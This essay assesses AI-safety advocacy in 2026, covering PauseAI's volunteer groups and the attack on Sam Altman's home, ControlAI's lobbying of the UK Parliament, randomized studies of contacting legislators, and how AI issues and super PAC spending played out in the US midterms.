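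A group's internal rules can't settle who will use the support it creates. One commenter on PauseAI's appeal passed on an argument that skilled political operators tend to take over popular movements. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US government set up to restrain the railroads but which the railroads arguably ended up using against competitors. AI companies might likewise support a pause that exempted their own "safety research". Da Rui replied that a takeover is a real threat, but that a clear demand and members who know what to watch for make it less likely. When somebody in PauseAI suggested guidelines for ethical investment, a member who had worked on climate change pointed out within minutes how companies could abuse them. This is encouraging, though a small group of committed volunteers has never faced the kind of pressure the commenter described.

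Open groups also take in frightened people. Rehman believes that AI could cause human extinction within two years, and told Huck that she cries about it a few times a week. A group that recruits people with this message should expect many members to be similarly distressed. Somebody has to welcome them, give them something useful to do and notice when one of them is in trouble or starts talking about violence. Volunteers can do part of this, but funders who pay for publicity also need to pay for moderators and local leaders.

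### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Earlier in the year he had written online about death, destiny and the risk of extinction from AI. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people for shooting at the house and released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to the first man.

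The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to a fictional war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Its policy is to publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence. Da Rui and Fournes think that a movement can recover from an association with violence if it acts fast, but that the result is catastrophic if it doesn't.

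Thirty-four messages in two years is fewer than two a month, so he was hardly a prominent member. A moderator would have had little reason to notice him unless the messages were threatening.

Some people take the attack as evidence that alarming messages can radicalize a few listeners. Violence can seem like the lesser evil to a young man who believes that everyone will die unless somebody stops a handful of executives. The attacker's writing and choice of name fit this reading. Language from within the movement can also encourage such thinking. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he had told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut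 the work down.

But one case can't show how often this happens, or whether the messages made this man violent, since he may have been looking for a cause. Many people who cheered the attack online seemed to be angry at billionaires rather than afraid of superintelligence, and people can feel that anger without watching videos about extinction. Transformer compares those who cheered with the admirers of the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

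Transformer leans toward the opposite reading, that organized politics gives angry people something lawful to do. Its main evidence is the climate movement, which has told the public for decades that the stakes are existential without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is helpful but loose, because climate change unfolds over decades and thousands of companies contribute to it, while warnings about AI often name a few people and a deadline of a few years. If the suspect is guilty, access to PauseAI's server did not prevent this attack, but posting in a chat room is very different from belonging to a local group whose members know each other.

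Both readings could be true. A video might frighten a million people and make one of them dangerous, and a local group might have given that person a better way to act. Testing this would require comparing several years of records of threats against AI companies with the amount of alarming coverage and the places where groups were active. Attacks are so rare that even good records might not settle the question.

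For now, the sensible precaution is to give worried viewers something to do. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), written for 80,000 Hours, offers seven projects for people who can't work on the problem full time. Having something to do will help most viewers, whether or not it prevents any violence. Someone already planning an attack is unlikely to be looking for a volunteer project, so groups also need to decide in advance who will call the police if they come across such a person.

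## Whether public pressure moves lawmakers

Emailing a legislator takes about five minutes, so many more viewers will do that than will run a local group. If those emails change what lawmakers do, a funder who counts only hires, organizers and donations misses much of what broad outreach achieves.

ControlAI is the best case for checking whether public pressure moves lawmakers. The British nonprofit seeks a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and has run a public campaign and private briefings of politicians at the same time.

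### From a video to an amendment

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. To reach more people, the group pays established creators to cover AI risk. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The creators keep their own opinions. Hank Green of SciShow told the newspaper that he takes the warnings seriously but leans toward thinking it's silly to expect AI to kill us.

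By January 2026, ControlAI had published 14 videos with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them. More than 30,000 people had used its online tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers in the UK and the US. These figures come from a summary by its founder, Andrea (2026). One person can send several messages, since an American has two senators and a representative to write to. The average was about five per person, so the number of messages greatly overstates the number of concerned voters. ControlAI also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK, whom it can ask to write again.

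Meanwhile, its staff wrote to UK parliamentarians to ask for meetings. They had no contacts in Parliament when they began in December 2024. At a meeting, they explain the risk of extinction and ask the politician to sign a short statement. Later, they encourage signatories to speak publicly and raise the matter in Parliament.

The most detailed account of the results is an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between MPs and members of the unelected House of Lords, and 32 were in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign beforehand signed.

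Two debates in the Lords followed. On 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat and to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment that would let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI gave input on the draft.

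The evaluators disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on the draft. The evaluators' conclusion that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to spend money on preventing extinction therefore warrants more caution than the number of signatures, which is fairly easy to check.

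### Emails and meetings

ControlAI's UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated 5 to 10 signatories, or 4 to 8% of the total. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. About three staff worked on the UK Parliament for 16 months, or about four staff-years. If they won all the other signatures, each brought in nearly 30 a year.

The timing also suggests that the briefings mattered more than the emails. According to lgonza, the emailing grew mainly in the second half of 2025 and does not explain most of the recruitment. About 46 peers also signed, even though they have no constituents and never face an election, so politicians can be persuaded without pressure from voters.

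But counting the peers also makes the emails look less effective than they were. Voters mostly write to people they can vote for, and only about 80 of the signatories hold elected seats. Five to ten out of 80 is 6 to 13%.

The meetings may not explain all the remaining signatures either. If each of the 160 meetings was with one uncommitted politician, a rate of 48.5% gives about 78 signatures. That leaves 47, or roughly 40 after subtracting the 5 to 10 from constituents' emails. The 48.5% excludes politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began, so some of the 40 signed in those ways, and some meetings may have included several politicians. Letters from voters could have influenced some of the 40, but nothing published shows whether they did.

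A share of signatures also doesn't measure value for money. If each email took five minutes, the 10,000 emails took about 830 hours, or half a working year. The letter-writers therefore produced 10 to 20 signatures per year of their time, compared with nearly 30 for the staff. That is worse but not hopeless, and ControlAI did not have to pay them. But it did have to find them, and neither account gives what it paid creators or how much staff time the public campaign took.

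On this evidence, a funder who wants more signatures in the UK should pay for another person to brief politicians before paying for another video. The case is weaker if the funder wants those politicians to act. The estimate of 5 to 10 signatures includes only those that came from emails alone. An MP who has had 20 letters about AI may accept a meeting more readily, listen more closely, or feel safer speaking in public afterwards, but the result would be attributed entirely to the meeting.

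The UK figures also cover only a small part of the emailing, because most of the messages went to American politicians. ControlAI has since put the number of messages at more than 195,000. It had the equivalent of 1.2 staff in the US, who met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices over about nine months. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose this. He was already in touch with the field, having recently appeared in a viral video with the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the messages influenced him.

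Canada is the closest example of briefings without letters, because Andrea's count of messages covers only the US and the UK. One staff member there met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. The Canadian Parliament then held hearings on AI risk, where ControlAI's founder and others from the field gave evidence. Briefings may therefore be enough to get a hearing, though a hearing commits a legislature to very little.

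### Eight other British campaigns

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight UK campaigns that had sought politicians' support. The table gives their figures for ControlAI and the three most useful comparisons. The last column is the number of signatures divided by the staff time spent on Parliament.

| Campaign | Main method | Lawmakers signed | Time | Staff on Parliament | Signatures per staff-year |
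|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Direct briefings | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Pressure from constituents | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Public pressure, local referendums | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | Mass letter-writing, coalition | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

The evaluators concluded that ControlAI recruited politicians at or near the fastest rate of the group, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign. Relative to staff time, however, Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, did about as well. Zero Hour works through constituents and has more than 75,000 registered supporters, whose time is not counted in that comparison. It also had an easier subject, because Parliament had adopted a target of net zero emissions before the campaign began. When ControlAI started, only one sitting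 legislator anywhere, the US representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, had a wealthy chairman and a sympathetic press, and polls showed that 61% of the public already supported a referendum. It recruited MPs nearly as fast as ControlAI recruited politicians of all kinds, and Britain later held the referendum.

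The Big Ask, a campaign for a law binding the UK government to cut carbon emissions, is the strongest case for public pressure. Friends of the Earth launched it with the singer Thom Yorke in May 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion in support. Signing such a motion commits an MP to little, and the Commons rarely debates one. Eighteen months after the launch, the government included a climate bill in its program for the year. The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008 and was the world's first binding national climate law.

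If all 200,000 people in the Big Ask campaign wrote once, each MP received about 310 letters. ControlAI's 10,000 UK emails come to about 15 per MP. ControlAI's campaign may have achieved little so far because it was too small, rather than because letters don't work. If so, a funder would have to choose between paying for a campaign near the scale of the Big Ask and not funding letters at all, since a slightly larger campaign might be as easy to ignore as the present one.

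The letters were not the only influence, though. By 2005 most people already accepted that the climate was changing. Friends of the Earth had 10 to 20 people lobbying Parliament and the support of a coalition of more than 100 organizations. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, backed a climate bill in 2006, and the Stern Review, a government-commissioned report on the economics of climate change, appeared a few weeks before the government announced its own bill. In the Big Ask, mass letter-writing and lobbying together preceded a law, but we can't tell from it how much the letters added.

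Greenpeace's Climate Vote campaign, with a total staff of 300 to 500 or more, collected 223,737 pledges from voters but generated only 10,315 emails to election candidates, or fewer than five for every 100 pledges. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent about the same number of emails. Campaigns can also lose their supporters in Parliament at an election. The Conservative Environment Network built a group of more than 130 MPs over 15 years and had 49 left after the 2024 election.

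The remaining three are poorer comparisons. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of sitting MPs who organized open letters, Results UK has built up its parliamentary membership over 40 years, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign directed its requests to local councillors rather than parliamentarians.

The evaluators chose to compare ControlAI with well-known, relatively successful campaigns. This is a demanding comparison, but it leaves out the letter-writing campaigns that achieved nothing, so it can't show how often public pressure leads to a law.

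### From a signature to a law

The evaluators rate signing ControlAI's statement as a serious commitment, but the statement is milder than the campaign's aims and doesn't call for a ban. It says that Nobel Prize winners and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It calls on the UK to introduce the binding rules it promised for the most powerful AI. A Labour MP could sign it and be asking only that a Labour government keep its promise.

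Most signatories are also backbenchers, members who hold no government post, while ministers decide which bills Parliament has time to pass. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI that ministers held with companies and other supporters of the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with roughly one with ControlAI.

Sobel's amendment was a first test of what the signatures could achieve. He tabled it as New Clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that extends the rules on protecting important computer systems. The full text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system running in one, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security failure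 that posed a catastrophic risk. They would have had to explain any such order to Parliament within seven days and report twice a year on possible causes of an emergency, including superintelligent AI.

Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the clause. Even if all of them had signed ControlAI's statement, they and Sobel would be only about a quarter of its MP signatories. On 2 June Sobel told the Commons that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data center, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

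The Commons debated the clause on 16 June along with many others but never voted on it. MPs voted on three other changes that day and rejected all three, according to a summary by the MP Valerie Vaz. The Bill then passed without a vote and went to the Lords with no shutdown power in it.

Lawmakers kept raising the idea after the clause was gone. In a July debate, parliamentarians complained that the Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). By September, peers were calling for a "kill switch" of their own (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

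On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects to a new government clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. The clause would not give ministers the power to switch off a data center, which Sobel had wanted. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and that the Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December.

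ControlAI may have helped to put AI on the government's agenda, and 22 months of briefings probably made some difference. But nobody has published evidence that the briefings or the emails led to the October amendment. It could have been a response to the news that AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the US, or to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had made headlines in September. Interviews with the officials who drafted the amendment would be better evidence of what prompted it than another count of signatures.

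ControlAI has since asked for much more. It drafted a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Sobel introduced it on 8 September. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their request is better evidence of commitment than the earlier statement because it called for a ban. The government replied that it did not support the bill. Backbenchers' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), and MPs often propose them just to draw attention to an issue (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*).

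Attention has grown. Davies (2026) reported on the morning of 19 November, in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, that the Welsh MP was due to open the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber that day. After almost two years, ControlAI can point to signatures, debates and a proposed ban, but not yet to a law.

### Experiments on contacting legislators

Researchers can test whether public pressure changes lawmakers' votes by choosing at random which legislators hear from voters, then comparing how the two groups vote. Campaign histories can't show what lawmakers would have done without that pressure.

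In a Michigan experiment by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole, constituents phoned randomly chosen state legislators to ask them to support a bill against bullying in schools. The calls raised the probability that a legislator would vote for the bill by about 12 percentage points (*Call Your Legislator*, 2015). In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, Bergan found that an email campaign for smoke-free workplaces raised support on key votes by about 20 points (*Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, 2009).

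These effects are large for something so cheap, but imprecise. Michigan has only 148 state legislators, and a simple comparison of two groups of 74 has a margin of error of up to 16 points. Statistical adjustments can narrow that margin, but the true effect could still be much smaller or larger than 12 points. The subjects were also easy. Few voters favor bullying, and a state legislator may hear from hardly anyone about most bills, so a handful of calls stands out. A member of Congress or a British MP gets far more mail.

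Party discipline is a bigger obstacle in Britain. In the closest of the three votes on the cyber bill, 162 MPs voted for the change and 246 against. Even if letters had the same effect as the calls in Michigan and won over 12% of the opponents, about 30 MPs, the change would still have failed by 216 to 192. To change a British bill, public pressure has to persuade the government, or enough of its MPs that ministers give way before a vote, as with the Big Ask.

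Congressional staff also give much less weight to identical messages from a template than to personalized ones. In one survey, about 70% of offices said that fewer than 50 personalized messages would be enough to make an undecided member consider doing what the writers asked, though this is what staff believe rather than what anyone observed. An easy online tool brings in more messages but also encourages people to send the template unchanged. ControlAI would probably do better with 1,000 people who explain in their own words why they are worried than with 10,000 who send the template.

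Letters may work mainly by giving lawmakers information they lack. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. A poll may therefore achieve some of what a letter-writing campaign does, for less money. But a lawmaker who learns from a poll that voters don't care about superintelligence may drop the subject.

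Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four field experiments on direct lobbying in two US state legislatures and found no detectable effect on lawmakers (*The Limits of Lobbying*). ControlAI's 48.5% is therefore no guarantee that its meetings change votes. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI are more open to the subject than those who refuse, and signing a statement is easier than voting against one's party.

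These experiments all tested letters or lobbying separately, so it remains an open question whether letters make ControlAI's meetings more effective. About 600 MPs had not signed its statement by May 2026, and it has about 50,000 UK subscribers, or about 77 per constituency. To test the effect of letters, ControlAI could pick half of those MPs at random, ask subscribers in their constituencies to write in the month before staff request a meeting, and send the other half only the request. If 20% of MPs normally accept, 600 MPs are just enough to reliably detect a rise to 30%, but not to 25%. If more of the MPs who had received letters agreed to meet and then signed, some of the credit now given to the briefings would belong to the letters and to the videos that recruited the letter writers.

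## Whether public concern becomes votes for regulation

Politicians read voters' letters partly because those voters can remove them from office. Americans elected a new Congress on November 3, 2026, after a year in which AI companies, their critics and both parties spent heavily on AI as an issue. Democrats took the House and the Senate, and dozens of localities voted against data centers. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Kleinman (2026) announced in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning".

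To check that claim, an evaluator has to measure opinion, salience and votes separately. Opinion is the side people take when a pollster asks them, and salience is how much the issue matters to them when they vote or act. For votes, the evaluator has to find out whether anyone would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue. A person can want strict rules for AI but seldom think about them and vote for the same party as always.

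### Polls that seem to disagree

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May 2026 that they opposed an AI data center in their own community. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people which industries the Democrats should crack down on. Respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

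How much AI seems to matter to voters depends heavily on how pollsters ask. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that over half of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, though more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. But in an NBC News poll in October, only 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the founder of Cygnal, whose post-election poll found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

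The answers are compatible because an exit poll lets one voter call five issues major factors, while the NBC question asks for a single issue. Someone with a rising electricity bill can truthfully call data centers a major factor in the exit poll and name the cost of living in the NBC poll. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this argument, noting that electricity prices are voters' main concern about data centers and that the cost of living was the most common top issue in the NBC poll.

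An evaluator who uses the wrong one of these numbers will badly misjudge the effect on elections. If 1% of voters choose mainly on AI, and three in ten of them would otherwise have voted for the other side, then 0.3% of voters switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so if everyone switches in the same direction, the gap between the candidates moves by 0.6 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race. If instead one in ten of the 56% switch, the gap moves by about 11 points, which would decide most competitive seats.

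Pollsters could better estimate how much AI affected votes by asking people how they would have voted if both candidates had held the same view on it. The exit polls give a partial answer. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, according to CBS News, but most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

None of these questions was about extinction, the subject of most outreach that safety groups fund. A 2025 survey by the nonprofit Seismic found that extinction ranked last among people's worries about AI. It could rank last and still worry many people, but a politician choosing which AI worry to campaign on has little reason to start with it.

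### Forty-one votes on data centers

Voters usually decide a single issue in a ballot measure, rather than choosing a candidate with positions on many. On November 3, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centers. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them and rejected 13 that would have helped builders, according to Mills. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

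In these places, voters turned public concern into regulation directly, without legislators. The result of 40 out of 41 is less representative than it sounds, because people tend to put data centers on the ballot where a project is already under way and its opponents have organized. Still, most campaigns lack this movement's ability to win in places that vote for different parties.

It is less certain what they were voting against. People complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. In focus groups, Cygnal's founder heard participants describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When he explained that data centers support services such as GPS and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine.

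Persily also thought that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, and that AI executives had added to them by warning about job losses and other risks. If he is right, warnings about AI influenced the local votes a little, but much of that influence came from the executives rather than from safety groups. A survey in the next town to hold such a vote could ask people for their reasons first, and then whether they had seen a video, book or advertisement about AI risk.

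### How long a message lasts

Polls can't show whether outreach caused an opinion, but randomized experiments can.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. But participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

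This is good evidence that a short message about catastrophe can change how people answer a survey shortly afterwards. It also offers some reassurance to people who fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. It doesn't show that anyone remembered the headlines a month later.

The effects of ordinary political advertising fade quickly. In 2006 Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw randomly varied when and how heavily the governor of Texas advertised in different parts of the state, using about $2 million of television and radio time. The television advertisements strongly affected which candidate people preferred, but the effect largely disappeared within a week or two. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman later combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and their best estimate was that the average effect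 on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact months before an election often seemed to have an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but that effect then faded.

Most of these experiments tried to persuade people to choose one candidate over another, and voters usually know which party they prefer. Opinions about superintelligence are less fixed, so a documentary may change more minds than a campaign advertisement, but the new opinions may also be easier to lose. For example, if a documentary changes the minds of 5% of its million viewers in July, or 50,000 people, and a tenth of them still hold the new view in November, it has produced 5,000 supporters by election day.

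A funder could measure this directly by recruiting 4,000 people, showing a randomly chosen half a documentary on AI risk, and showing the others an unrelated film of the same length. A day, a month and six months later, it would ask everyone whether they want AI regulated and which issue matters most to them, and offer them a link for writing to their legislator. With 2,000 people in each group, the difference in support for regulation would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The study would also have a fair chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share who put AI first. That chance would be lower at six months, when some people will have dropped out.

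### What the AI super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors.

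Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic and said by the end of June that it had raised $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Each network has one arm that supports Republicans and another that supports Democrats.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Public First alone reported spending over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to a Bloomberg report of November 7. The two totals probably don't cover the same things, because Leading the Future spent about $18 million on one New York primary and the general election, which together with Public First's $63 million exceeds $79 million. Public First's total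 may include state races or running costs.

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that earlier in the race each network showed reporters a poll suggesting that its own side was making a difference, and that the two polls had starkly different results. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

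Both men were Democrats, so party can't explain the result. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing for or against regulation. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them (Fortune, 2026). Public First's $15 million may have offset some of the attacks on Bores, but it did not win him the seat. The same sum would have paid for more than 90 documentaries at the cost of AI in Context's first, or for four years of PauseAI's largest proposed budget.

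The table lists general election contests where AI groups spent money and that White (2026) counts as competitive in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
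| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
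| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger regulation. Republicans lost eight of the nine races, so someone could have predicted nearly all the results from the candidates' parties, without knowing about the AI money. Public First got the result it wanted in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, but not in Alabama, where it supported one.

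### Safe seats and cryptocurrency money

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White's *Election results* page defines a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one side.

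An evaluator can correct for this by estimating each candidate's chance of winning without the money. Suppose a network supports ten candidates who each have a 95% chance and two who each have a 50% chance. Without its money, they would win an average of 10.5 races. If 11 of the 12 win, the network can advertise a 92% success rate, but that is only half a win above the average and could easily be luck.

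Public First's 10 wins out of 17 need the same correction. So does the record of Tomorrow Together, a committee supporting candidates who want AI and data center regulation. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, it won all six races in which it spent. The estimates should also account for the national mood, because a Democrat with an even chance in August had a much better chance by November.

Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million in general election spending into safe seats. This may have earned the group some goodwill from future members of Congress, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what voters think of AI.

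Combined figures for the two industries also make the AI companies' defeat look bigger than it was. Crypto super PACs spent about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million. As of the morning after the election, the industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent against the Democrat Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race. AI super PACs spent about $8 million backing the losing candidates in the table, a tenth of their total spending.

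The results may still affect how members of Congress behave. White argues that much of these networks' power comes from politicians' fear of them, and a politician who has just watched Brown win against $64 million in spending has less reason to be afraid. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing their tactics before election day in response to a backlash from both parties, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

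### Other explanations for the Democrats' win

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping to fuel the Democratic victories. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI played a role but did not decide people's votes, except on ballot measures and in some local races. The size of the swing supports Hashim's view. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. Kansas elected a Democratic senator for the first time since 1932. A change that large and widespread probably had national causes, such as President Trump's unpopularity, high prices, and corruption, which was a constant theme of the campaign.

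Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from 1 for an AI skeptic to 5 for an AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans (87%) who had lost by the time it published were boosters. This doesn't show that being a booster hurt them, because Republicans lost almost everywhere that year and Newsweek doesn't give the share of boosters among those who kept their seats. If that share was also 87%, a high score did no harm. On data centers, the ratings also partly measure party, since Newsweek reports an average of 3.64 for Republicans in Congress and 1.97 for Democrats.

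Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, according to Newsweek, nearly twice what the AI super PACs spent on all their races. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found anti-technology or anti-data-center advertisements in more than 130 Democratic campaigns for Congress and governor. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat an opponent she had called "Data Center Darline".

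Yet Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't, Reason reports. Its explanation is that nearly every candidate had turned against data centers by November, so attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue. A party could test the effect of the advertisements by randomly choosing which cities see one about data centers and which see one about prices, as the Texas researchers did with the timing and amount of advertising.

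The data center message was also largely about money. A Democratic consultant told Newsweek that voters saw companies getting tax breaks while their own electricity and water costs went up. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met young union members who feared that AI would eliminate the careers they were just starting. Voters with any of these concerns might support AI regulation without having heard an argument about extinction.

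Climate Power, a climate campaign with an interest in the issue, publicized a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage with battleground voters on AI data centers (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). The poll is evidence that data centers were a good issue for Democrats, but it doesn't measure how many votes they gained from it.

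Reason's explanation suggests that an issue can change policy without changing who wins, if both candidates shift their positions because they fear voters. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) adds that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had included hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. An evaluator should therefore record what candidates said about AI at the start and end of a campaign, as well as who won.

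The best test of whether data centers also moved votes would be to compare the swing to the Democrats in counties that had a proposed data center with the swing in counties that didn't but had similar income, population and voting history. If both groups swung by 8 points, data centers probably added little. If the first group swung by 11 points and the second by 8, that would suggest data centers added about 3.

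### Attention after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Events can be a much larger source of public concern than outreach. For example, attention surged after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, without any outreach budget paying for it.

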